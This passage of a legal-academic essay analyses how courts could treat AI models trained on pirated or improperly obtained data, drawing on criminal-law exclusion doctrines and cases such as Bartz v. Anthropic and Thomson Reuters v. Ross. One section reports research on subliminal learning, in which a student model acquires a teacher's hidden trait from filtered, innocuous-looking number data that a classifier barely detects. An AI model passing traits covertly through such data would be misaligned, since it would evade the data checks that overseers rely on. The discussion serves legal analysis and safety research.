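Meta's conduct suggests that it considered books valuable. Judge Vince Chhabria explained in *Kadrey* that books are long, consistent and usually well written, which helps a model learn to work with large amounts of text at once. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether training on it was worthwhile, and planned to arrange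 licences if it was. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences, it decided to use the pirated copies. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim, but he did not base that ruling on books lacking value.

Meta also ran ablations in which it replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model, according to the news blog newscontroller (2025). One experiment used fiction together with books on science and technology, and the other used only fiction. Llama's benchmark scores rose notably both times, according to an internal document disclosed in the lawsuit. Because the books replaced other text, the experiments measured how much more the books helped than the text Meta removed. They don't show how Llama would have performed with an equal amount of text from lawfully obtained books.

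Jia and Nagaraj, of the University of California, Berkeley, questioned commercial models to test whether their answers about a book were more accurate if the book was in Books3. They assembled 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3, and took up to 100 short passages from each. Every passage contained exactly one name, which they hid and asked the model to supply. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the hidden name was Grover, the character pulling his feet up onto a branch. The task is hard, and people in earlier research scored 0% on similar questions.

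Comparing a model's answers about books in Books3 with its answers about other books could mislead, because the books in Books3 might also be better known. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication as an instrumental variable. Books3 contains many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2020, so a book published in 2018 was much more likely to be included than one from 2022. If the year affects a model's answers only by changing a book's chance of being included, then better answers about books from the well-covered years must come from Books3.

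Jia and Nagaraj reported these effects in their February 2025 draft:

| Model | Average score | Gain from inclusion in Books3 | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 percentage points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Gemini | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Claude | 14% | 1.0 point | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 points, not distinguishable from zero | None detected |

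The gains for the two OpenAI models look large partly because those models started from lower scores. In absolute terms, a book's inclusion in Books3 helped a model answer one to three more questions per hundred.

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects to calling this an effect on "performance" and points out that earlier researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation. A model that remembers Grover's name isn't necessarily any better at translating a letter or summarising a report, and Sag thinks the test reveals "almost nothing" about such abilities. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that their measure is narrow, but also write that they can refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect. Their results don't refute that claim for general performance, because they measured a book's effect on questions about that same book, whereas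 Meta's expert was talking about its effect on general benchmarks.

The comparison may also understate how much Books3 mattered to Llama, which is the same problem as with sources A and B. Jia and Nagaraj got the text of their test books from LibGen, including the books that were not in Books3. Meta had also trained on LibGen, so its newer models' training data may include many of the comparison books.

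For famous books, those with more than 1,000 reviews on Goodreads, inclusion in Books3 appeared to make the models worse at supplying names, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. Training on a book's full text is unlikely to make a model worse at remembering it, so the year of publication may affect the answers in some other way. A book from 2022, for instance, had less time to collect reviews and quotations online before the models were trained. Jia and Nagaraj's main results held after they adjusted for ratings and reviews, but that may not remove the whole difference.

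The study is good evidence that including a book in a pirated collection can leave a measurable trace in a commercial model, but a court couldn't use it to determine what share of the model's value came from piracy.

### Why a small share of the data can matter

Jia and Nagaraj found larger effects for less popular books, and their explanation is persuasive. A model can learn the names in a bestseller from reviews, summaries and fan sites, but an obscure novel may be the only source for its characters' names. The effect of tainted data on a particular ability depends on how much other material in the dataset teaches the same thing, and the tainted share of all tokens is a poor measure of that.

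Suppose a chatbot has learned 100 languages, and pirated Faroese books make up 0.01% of its training data, which contains hardly any other Faroese text. Without the books, the model's score in Faroese falls from 60 to 5, but its average across all 100 languages falls by only 0.55 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A Faroese publisher could truthfully say that the model's Faroese depends on the books, even though the developer would also be right that they made almost no difference to the model as a whole.

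The court should therefore decide which gain to measure before anyone runs an experiment. If the developer sells a Faroese translation service, the books are responsible for most of its value. That could justify taking the profits from the service or stopping the model from being used for it. It wouldn't justify destroying the model's abilities in the other 99 languages, which a rule covering any use "in part" would allow. Wilf-Townsend makes a similar point about Shakespeare, whose works help a chatbot quote and discuss the plays but probably do little to help it write software.

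A higher test score also may not bring in more money. A hospital might buy a diagnostic model because it scores two points higher, or no customer might notice the difference. An accountant has to connect the engineer's result to sales, prices or the cost of licensing similar data. Meta's discussions about spending $100 million on licences are useful evidence because they took place before the company had a lawsuit to defend.

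### What a court could demand

The easiest evidence to obtain is what the developer already has. A court can order the developer to hand over internal ablations, messages about why it wanted the data, and records of what it used. Mukherjee and Chang propose dataset lists in which each file has a digital fingerprint, so that nobody could alter the list unnoticed. Only the other side's outside lawyers and experts would see these records.

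If the records leave the question open, the court can order new ablations. Engineers would train small models with and without the tainted data and compare them. Several choices can change the outcome:

- They should remove every tainted copy of the disputed material, or duplicates will hide its effect.
- They need to decide whether to replace the missing text. Leaving a gap measures what the data added, while filling it with lawful text measures how much better the tainted data were than a substitute.
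- They should repeat each run, since one pair of models may differ by chance.
- They should fix the tests in advance. A developer will prefer a broad benchmark that makes the effect look small, and a claimant will prefer questions about its own books.

Experiments on small models can also mislead. Jia and Nagaraj found that Books3 had no effect on Llama 8B but a clear effect on the much larger Llama 70B. A court that relied on an ablation of an 8-billion-weight model might conclude that the books didn't matter at any size. Running the experiment at several sizes would show whether the effect grows, but the court would still have to rely on some guesswork about the largest model.

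Someone also has to explain the results to a judge. Mukherjee and Chang propose a neutral expert, who could test the model privately and report the findings without revealing its weights to a competitor. Federal judges already screen scientific testimony for reliability and could ask how often the expert's method had predicted the effects of actual retraining.

Some uncertainty will remain, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Wilf-Townsend notes that the claimant in an ordinary disgorgement case typically has to provide evidence for a reasonable estimate of the gain. Under the Copyright Act, the infringer has to separate the profits that came from infringement from those that didn't. The second approach suits AI training better because the developer is best placed to run the experiments. If the developer failed to preserve its training records when it could foresee a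 lawsuit, Mukherjee and Chang would let the court assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

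## When a later model is too remote from the original wrong

Even when an engineer can trace part of a model's value to improperly obtained data, the connection may run through several models and companies over many years. American criminal courts handle such remote connections through the attenuation doctrine, which makes an exception when the connection to the original wrong has weakened enough.

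### Brown and Strieff

The main factors come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Illinois* (1975). Two Chicago detectives investigating a murder broke into Richard Brown's apartment, searched it, and arrested him at gunpoint when he came home. They had no warrant and too little evidence to arrest him. At the station they read him the Miranda warnings, which inform suspects of their rights to silence and a lawyer. He made one incriminating statement less than two hours after the arrest and another later that night. The Illinois courts admitted both because they thought the warnings had broken the link between the arrest and the statements.

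The justices reversed. If a warning were a "cure-all", police could arrest people illegally, read the card, and keep whatever they learned. As in *Wong Sun*, the Court declined to adopt a but-for rule. It told judges to consider three things, with the burden of proof on the prosecution:

- how much time passed between the illegal act and the evidence
- whether anything significant happened in between
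- how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was

Nothing significant had happened between Brown's arrest and his first statement, and the detectives admitted that they had arrested him to question him. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed only in part, would have required clear proof of a break in the chain after a flagrant abuse, such as a meeting with a lawyer, but much less after a "technical" violation, such as an arrest on a warrant that a court later found invalid.

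In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the factors favored different outcomes. A detective watching a suspected drug house stopped Edward Strieff as he left, without enough reason to suspect him. A records check turned up an old warrant for a traffic violation, so the detective arrested Strieff, searched him, and found methamphetamine. Only minutes passed between the stop and the search, which favored exclusion. But the warrant was valid, predated the investigation, and obliged the detective to make the arrest. The majority also thought he had been negligent at most, and saw no sign of "systemic or recurrent police misconduct". The Court therefore allowed the drugs as evidence.

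Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, didn't accept that the warrant was an intervening event. Utah had more than 180,000 misdemeanor warrants in its database, so finding one was unsurprising, and the detective ran the check as part of the illegal stop. A contributor to SCOTUSblog, a website about the Supreme Court, criticised the majority for treating the factors as a checklist. On this view, attenuation is about proximate cause, or whether a connection is close enough for the law to act on, and it marks "the point of diminishing returns of the deterrence principle".

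Suppose a company pirates books to build a series of models. The threat of losing only the first one won't deter it much. But if a stranger builds something unexpected from the fifth model ten years later, the threat of destroying that product probably wouldn't have affected the company's decision to pirate the books.

### Why time matters less for models

Time mattered in *Brown* because the pressure of an arrest wears off. Someone who goes home and returns days later, as Wong Sun did, has had a chance to decide freely whether to talk. A model's weights, however, don't change in storage, so a model that could reproduce a pirated novel when its developer saved the file will still be able to do so in ten years.

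The commercial advantage wears off. A developer that used pirated books to release a model six months early may have collected most of the benefit before any court rules. Thomson Reuters sued Ross, the legal research startup, in 2020, and the appeals court ruled in 2026. After a delay that long, destroying an old model may achieve little, and taking the profits it earned may be more useful.

A court shouldn't count the passage of time in the developer's favor. If it did, a developer could improve its legal position by concealing its piracy and then dragging out the lawsuit. Further training on lawful data is more relevant than elapsed time, because it can change what the weights contain. Someone would still have to test the later model to find out how much it retains from the pirated data.

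### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers often use a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for each table of weights:

new weights = W₀ + (α/*r*) × BA

The original table, W₀, stays frozen. Training fills in two much smaller tables, B and A. The rank, *r*, sets their size, and α scales their effect. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

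Every original weight is therefore still there, and subtracting the small addition restores the earlier model exactly. It would be strange to say that this addition separates the new model from the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the weights, but it still starts from the weights that earlier training produced.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. If one of two models is tainted, its weights count for half of the average, but its abilities needn't fall by half. The merged model might still reproduce a passage perfectly or not at all, so a court would need to test it.

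In both cases a developer chose to keep using the tainted model, whereas the warrant in *Strieff* already existed and left the detective no choice. An unrelated hospital that trains an open model on thousands of its own scans comes closer to an intervening event, because it acts for its own reasons and contributes data the first developer never had. Its model still contains the tainted weights, but the value added by the scans does not come from the original wrong.

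### What a student model gets from its teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs instead of copying its weights, so the student seems more remote from the original wrong than a model that copies them. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured what carries over from teacher to student. They trained a teacher, a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, on a million excerpts from the web. They then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in the same excerpts. For comparison, they trained another model of the student's size on the excerpts without a teacher.

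The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and repeated the experiment with two other model families. The last column below, calculated from their perplexity figures, shows what share of the teacher's lead over the comparison model the student gained.

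| Family | Excerpts memorised by teacher | By comparison model | By student | Share of teacher's lead gained by student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 19% |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 78% |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 78% |

In two of the three families, most of the teacher's advantage passed to the student, but very little memorised text did. The Pythia teacher had memorised 1,955 excerpts that the comparison model had not, and the student picked up only 18 of them. Students trained on the teacher's written text instead of its probabilities picked up 2.7 times as many of these teacher-only excerpts. A company distilling a rival's chatbot would often have to train on text, since it may see only the written answers.

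A student model can therefore benefit a great deal from its teacher without reproducing the teacher's training data. This supports Mukherjee and Chang's decision to base their presumption of taint on lineage instead of similarity. Borkar and colleagues didn't directly measure laundering, though, because they included the excerpts in their student models' training data, whereas a company trying to launder pirated novels would keep them out of the second model's training data.

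Filtering the synthetic data, the text that the first model writes for the second, is worth doing because it prevents some copying. But it has the same weakness as the warnings in *Brown*. If filtering always removed the taint, developers could pirate whatever they liked and filter afterwards.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can also miss things that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire a teacher's trait from data that seemed to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe that study and repeat part of it:

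1. They instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. They throw out any answer that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a student on these numbers, starting from the same model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the reproduction confirmed the general finding of Cloud and colleagues for animals, though "elephant", "dog" and "tiger" became less common in the answers of students trained on numbers from teachers told to favor those animals. The effect was larger for politicians. A student whose teacher had been told to favor Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student, whose teacher had no such instruction. A classifier trained to distinguish a trait-bearing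 teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

The shared starting model appears to matter. One explanation is that models with the same starting weights organise information in the same way, so adjusting the student to match the teacher on one task also moves it towards the teacher on others. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) tests this explanation on a small system for recognising handwritten digits. However, shared starting weights may not be enough. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports no transfer to a small student that began with the same random weights as its teacher but was trained on the data in a different order. The researchers tried only one set of training options for that pair.

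Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found it peaks at a certain LoRA rank and disappears when all the weights are trained. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A Qwen model normally answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time, but only 12.9% of the time when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

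The reproduction doesn't settle this dispute, because van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 throughout. They found almost no effect in a third model, Ministral 8B, but other ranks might have given a different result. The main experiments by Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it adjusts the weights. The amount of data may matter too, since *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that traits can show up more clearly as the student trains on more of the teacher's output.

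The fairly narrow lesson for tainted data is that a clean-looking dataset doesn't prove nothing was passed on. These experiments don't show a student reconstructing a book from random numbers, and a favorite animal is far less information than a novel. The concern is greatest if a company trains an open model on stolen records and then uses its outputs to train a fresh copy of the same open model. When the two models have different origins, the student is more likely to pick things up in the ordinary way, by learning from good answers.

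A court's expert could test whether a later model benefited from disputed data used to train an earlier one. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) has a suitable design. A teacher model trains on a set of test questions, a student model trains only on the teacher's unrelated outputs, and the researchers check whether the student gets better at the test. The expert could replace the test questions with the disputed data.

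### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross includes a real example of an intermediate step. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross wanted to build a competing search tool. According to the ABA Journal, it asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

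Ross then hired a company called LegalEase to write training material. According to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase and its subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for that question. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its system on them.

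The finished tool showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, so its output contained no headnotes. The evidence of copying was in the memos. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the Delaware district court, looked at 2,830 headnotes that one of Ross's experts had identified as close to memo questions. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so similar to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

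In 2023, Bibas had largely refused to decide the case without a trial. He changed his mind on February 11, 2025, and ruled that Ross's use of the 2,243 headnotes infringed copyright and was not fair use. The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, in order to compete directly with it.

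Both sides of the wider copyright debate saw the ruling as significant. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) welcomes its implications on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

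The case is limited authority on attenuation. Ross didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's actions or that LegalEase had copied headnotes, so the Third Circuit never had to decide whether using a contractor weakened the link. The appeal also concerned infringement and fair use, and did not decide what should happen to the trained system.

Still, the memos probably would not count as an intervening event, because Ross commissioned them and got from them the material it had failed to license. The result might have been different if LegalEase's lawyers had read the opinions and written their own questions, because the memos would then have used little of the Westlaw editors' work.

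### Flagrancy in a company

Judges in criminal cases usually assess what one or two officers did, but in a company, one person may download a dataset, another may approve it, and a third may train the model without knowing where the data came from. Looking only at the last person would make nearly every violation look innocent.

*Strieff* offers a better distinction, between isolated and systemic mistakes. The case of an engineer who downloads a pirate library against company policy, and whose employer deletes it on finding out, differs greatly from that of executives who approve piracy after licensing talks fail. Sotomayor adds that many unlawful stops by well-meaning officers are "the product of institutionalized training procedures". Similarly, if a company tells its engineers to collect everything and never asks them to check the source, their good faith shouldn't help it much. A court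 could look at who approved the data, what checks the company required, and what it did when someone raised a concern.

A refused licence is more ambiguous evidence. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross acted in bad faith by going to LegalEase after the refusal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. The refusal proves that Ross knew whose material it was. But a company may ask for a licence just to avoid a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that being refused permission doesn't count against fair use. A developer could have been honestly wrong about Ross's defence, since a federal judge changed his mind about it, but it is much harder to be honestly wrong about downloading books from a pirate site.

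### Developers who build on a tainted open model

Suppose a small firm downloads a popular open model and fine-tunes it on licensed medical records. Two years later, a court finds that the original developer trained the model on stolen patient files. The firm's only good argument is that it did nothing wrong, since the passage of time doesn't help it and fine-tuning has left the tainted weights in place.

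Powell's lenient treatment of technical violations suggests that this should carry some weight. Copyright law is stricter, since someone can infringe without knowing it, although innocence may reduce the damages. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported that Bibas rejected Ross's innocent-infringement defence. That ruling has little bearing on the small firm, because Ross had ordered the memos itself.

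Destroying the firm's model immediately would mostly punish the wrong company. But if every later user could keep a tainted model forever, a developer could launder it by releasing it to the public. A sensible compromise would be to excuse the firm's use before it learned of the problem, then give it a reasonable period to move to a clean model. If the firm used LoRA, it would have to train new B and A matrices, because the existing ones were made for the old model's weights. But it could reuse the licensed records, and the court could make the original developer pay for the work.

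### A rule for remote models

A court could treat a later model as too remote from the original wrong if its developer proves that:

1. tests on the later model show that the tainted data contribute little to its value, and that it doesn't reproduce protected text or private facts from them;
2. the developer is independent of the original wrongdoer and built the model for its own purposes;
3. the developer made reasonable checks, didn't know about the wrong, and acted promptly when it found out.

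Age, filtering, fine-tuning, merging and distillation wouldn't be enough by themselves to make a later model too remote. The more flagrant the original wrong, the stronger the proof should be. A company that committed the wrong couldn't use this exception for its own later models because it would fail the second condition. It would need a different defence.

The rule is hard to apply because "little" has no natural threshold, and a contribution is even harder to measure across several models than in one. The third condition also has nothing to do with causation. If two developers held identical models, a court would let only the one that had made proper checks keep its model. That makes sense if the aim is deterrence, but not if the aim is to take away an unjustified gain, because both developers have the same gain.

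Reasonable checks are also hard to define. Companies will avoid asking where a model came from if the standard is low, but small firms will fail a high standard because developers of open models often don't publish a full list of their training data. A court could start by asking whether a firm had checked what the original developer had published and any public warnings at the time, but a careful firm could do this and still build on a model trained on stolen data.

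## Lawful data the developer had, or would have had

A company that pirated its own training data can't claim to be remote from the wrong, but it may argue that it also had a lawful copy of the data, or that it would have obtained one. American criminal courts have an exception for each argument. The independent source exception depends on what the police actually did, while inevitable discovery requires a judge to decide what they would have done.

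### Murray and Kastigar

*Murray v. United States* (1988) concerned a warehouse search in South Boston. In April 1983, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper out of the warehouse. Agents later lawfully seized both vehicles and found marijuana in them. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left without touching them. They applied for a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. About eight hours after the first entry, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales.

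By four votes to three, the US Supreme Court held that the second search could be an independent source, even though it turned up the same bales. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that the search would not be independent if what the agents saw when they first went in had "prompted" them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate about it and influenced his decision. The trial judge had never explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant without going in first, so the Court sent the case back to settle that question.

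Scalia thought the ruling gave police no reason to break in. An officer who already had enough evidence for a warrant would be foolish to enter illegally, because he would later have to convince a judge that nothing he saw had affected his decision to seek the warrant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the officer had little to lose. He could look inside, skip the paperwork if the place was empty, and get a warrant if it wasn't. The only direct evidence that he had planned to get a warrant all along would be his own testimony, so Marshall wanted proof from facts that a court could check.

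Prosecutors face a heavier burden under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), a US Supreme Court case about witnesses who refused to testify before a grand jury even after a judge granted them immunity. The Court held that the government could compel them to testify if prosecutors did not later use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witnesses. Witnesses who are later prosecuted need only show that they testified under immunity about related matters. Prosecutors must then prove that their evidence comes from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony, which they can't use even as an "investigatory lead". Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the witness's protection does not depend on the prosecutors' "integrity and good faith".

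Authors who sue a developer are in a similar position because they can't see what its engineers did with their books. But *Kastigar* protects a constitutional right, and authors have no such right against a private company. A court could therefore make the developer prove where its data came from without forbidding every indirect use of the improperly obtained data.

### Buying the books after pirating them

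Suppose a developer pirates a million novels, trains a model on them, and then buys copies of them all. The purchase doesn't give the existing model an independent source, because its weights still came from the pirated files. Similarly, getting the warrant in *Murray* wasn't enough, and the agents had to go back with it and seize the bales. The equivalent for the developer is to train a new model on the copies it bought.

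For the new model, a judge would have to ask whether the piracy prompted the purchase. Meta's plan to test LibGen first and license the books only if they proved useful closely resembles the search Marshall worried about. If Meta had then bought the licences because its experiment went well, the purchase would have failed Scalia's test. A developer that already had a contract to receive every new title from a publisher would be in a much better position.

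A model retrained on bought copies of the same books should behave much like the first one. If the developer's only wrong was failing to pay for the books, an order to retrain therefore works mainly as a fine, and the court could simply impose a fine instead.

A court can't tell from the model whether the developer used a pirated copy of a text or a bought one. Training software computes each change to the weights from the text it reads, so two copies with the same words in the same order produce the same changes. Extraction tests, ablations and influence scores will therefore give the same result for both.

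Real copies sometimes differ. A pirated e-book might contain a note from the uploader, or a scanning error that appears in no other version. If the model reproduces that error, the developer very probably trained on that file or a copy of it. But developers clean their files before training, so the absence of such traces proves little.

That leaves the developer's records. To prove an independent source, it would need to produce:

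- receipts for the books, dated before the training run
- a digital fingerprint of each original file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character
- a log connecting every file used in the run to one of those originals

The developer has to fingerprint the files before cleaning them, because a scan of a printed book and a pirated e-book are different files, but their text may be identical once an engineer has removed the headers and page numbers.

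A developer that keeps pirated and purchased books on the same servers may also have trouble proving independence, because its engineers could have used either. Scalia warned of the same problem when police keep seized goods in their possession, writing that independence "may well be difficult to establish."

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic bought and scanned printed books, including some it had already pirated. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), the company downloaded about five million books from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi in 2021 and 2022. Fortune reported that Anthropic acknowledged it had used pirated books to save time and money. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued on behalf of authors whose books the company had taken.

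In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled separately on each use of the books. He held that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic had put the books to a very different purpose. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes his reasoning at length. He compared the models to people who read the classics, memorise them, and then write something of their own. When the authors objected that AI would produce a flood of competing books, Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

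Judge Alsup accepted the scanning because each digital copy replaced a printed one, which Anthropic destroyed, and there was no evidence that anyone shared the new copy outside the company (quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, 2025).

The pirated library was different because Anthropic had kept the files as a permanent collection, even after deciding never to train on them again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that not every copy had been necessary for training or used for it. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it used them for training and discarded them immediately. But Sookman (2025) noted that Alsup didn't decide that question, because Anthropic had built a library. Rights holders welcomed this part of the ruling but were unhappy with the rest. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis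 but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance accuses Alsup of glossing over the harm to the market for the books.

Mukherjee and Chang rely on Alsup's ruling about later purchases to argue that buying a book doesn't cure the original piracy. They are right about liability for the download, but a court would still have to decide which copies were used to train a particular model.

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages, but the parties settled first for $1.5 billion. The Copyright Act allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could have owed between $362 million and $72 billion for the 482,460 books. The settlement is about four times the minimum. Alsup called it "fair" when he gave preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*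 (2025).

Authors received nothing for most of the seven million downloads. The Authors Guild explains that a book qualified for payment only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines. Many books were unregistered, and many files were duplicates or foreign editions.

By the time Judge Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the eligible books. She cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Two groups of lawyers and one author then appealed. Despite the appeals, the Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site announced in November that the first payments, about 70% of each award, would probably go out in the week of November 23.

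The authors released Anthropic only from claims over what it did with the listed books before August 25, 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). *Judge endorses Anthropic's $1.5 bn copyright settlement* reported that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep the books it bought and scanned. It doesn't have to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement set no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out, so the next court will have to decide what to do about models.

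Anthropic has certified that it used nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi in its commercial models. This is in effect an independent source claim, and no court has tested it. According to the Washington Post, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the certification concerns the "specific digital copies of books" covered by the agreement. If that wording is accurate, Claude could have learned from the same books through the scans of printed copies without making the certification false. As Lieff Cabraser describes it, the certification also doesn't cover Books3, another pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded.

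Testing Claude can't show whether Anthropic trained it on the pirated copies (Fortune, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026), because the copies Anthropic bought would contain the same text. If a court had applied the burden of proof from *Kastigar*, Anthropic would have had to show the judge its training records.

### Choices made with the help of the tainted model

Suppose a developer throws away its tainted model and trains a new one entirely on books it bought. Its engineers still remember what they learned from the old one. They may know, for instance, that it worked best when books made up a fifth of the training data. *Kastigar* bars prosecutors from using compelled testimony this way, as an investigatory lead. Scalia's test in *Murray* is also strict, since he asked whether the illegal search had "any effect in producing the warrant".

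Whether this should count against the new model depends on what the engineers reused:

| What the engineers reuse | What can pass to the new model | Is the new model independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights | Almost nothing from any book | Yes, but the developer saved the cost of finding them |
| The mix of books, web pages and code | Knowledge of which kinds of text are useful | Largely, with the same saving |
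| A filter that picks web pages resembling the pirated books | Some of the books' style and subject matter | Doubtful |
| Text written by the tainted model, or its scores for other text | Skills, facts and perhaps passages | No |
| The tainted weights, as a starting point | Potentially everything | No |

Settings are less worrying than text because they hold far less information. Twenty settings, each with a thousand possible values, contain about 200 bits (20 × log₂ 1,000). A novel of 600,000 characters contains roughly 600,000 bits, even if a very good compression program reduces it to one bit per character. The settings therefore can't carry the novel into the new model. They can still be valuable, because finding them may have taken hundreds of trial runs.

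If a court applied *Kastigar* strictly, almost everything a company built after pirating a library would be tainted, because its engineers can't forget what they learned. A better rule would make the developer pay for what it saved by reusing settings and data mixes, and would treat reusing the tainted model's text, scores or weights as continued use of that model.

In a flagrant case, a court could ask for more. Marshall thought the clearest independent source was a separate investigation, shielded from anything the illegal search revealed. A developer could give a second team only lawful data and published research, and have that team choose the settings again using small trial runs. If the second team arrived at much the same mix, the developer would also have good evidence that the tainted model contributed little to the original choice.

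### Nix v. Williams

*Nix v. Williams* (1984), the case that established inevitable discovery, arose from the murder of ten-year-old Pamela Powers, who disappeared from a YMCA building in Des Moines, Iowa, on Christmas Eve 1968. The suspect, Robert Williams, surrendered to police in Davenport. Police told his lawyer that they wouldn't question him on the drive back to Des Moines. During the drive, however, a detective remarked that snow was coming and that the girl's parents deserved a Christian burial for her. Williams then led the officers to her body.

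The Supreme Court later held that the detective had violated Williams's right to a lawyer. At a second trial, prosecutors didn't use his statements, but they did use evidence from the body. Williams argued that this was fruit of the poisonous tree.

The US Supreme Court disagreed because a search was already approaching the body. About 200 volunteers had been working westward across two counties in small teams, each assigned a square of the map. When the organisers called off the search to meet Williams, one team was two and a half miles from the body. The man in charge testified that he had obtained a map of the next county and would have continued into it. The volunteers had been told to check culverts, and the body lay beside one. According to testimony, they would have found it in another three to five hours.

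The government only had to prove that lawful discovery was more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. It didn't have to prove that the detective had acted in good faith. Justice Brennan, dissenting, wanted clear and convincing proof because the lawful discovery had never happened. The majority thought this unnecessary because, in its view, the exception concerned "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification" and involved no speculation.

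Lower courts have found it harder to avoid speculation. The Eighth Circuit has required that police were actively pursuing a lawful investigation when they broke the law, while the Tenth Circuit has not. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 61*, the Seventh Circuit held in 1995 that a good reason to get a warrant isn't enough without a chain of events that would have led to one.

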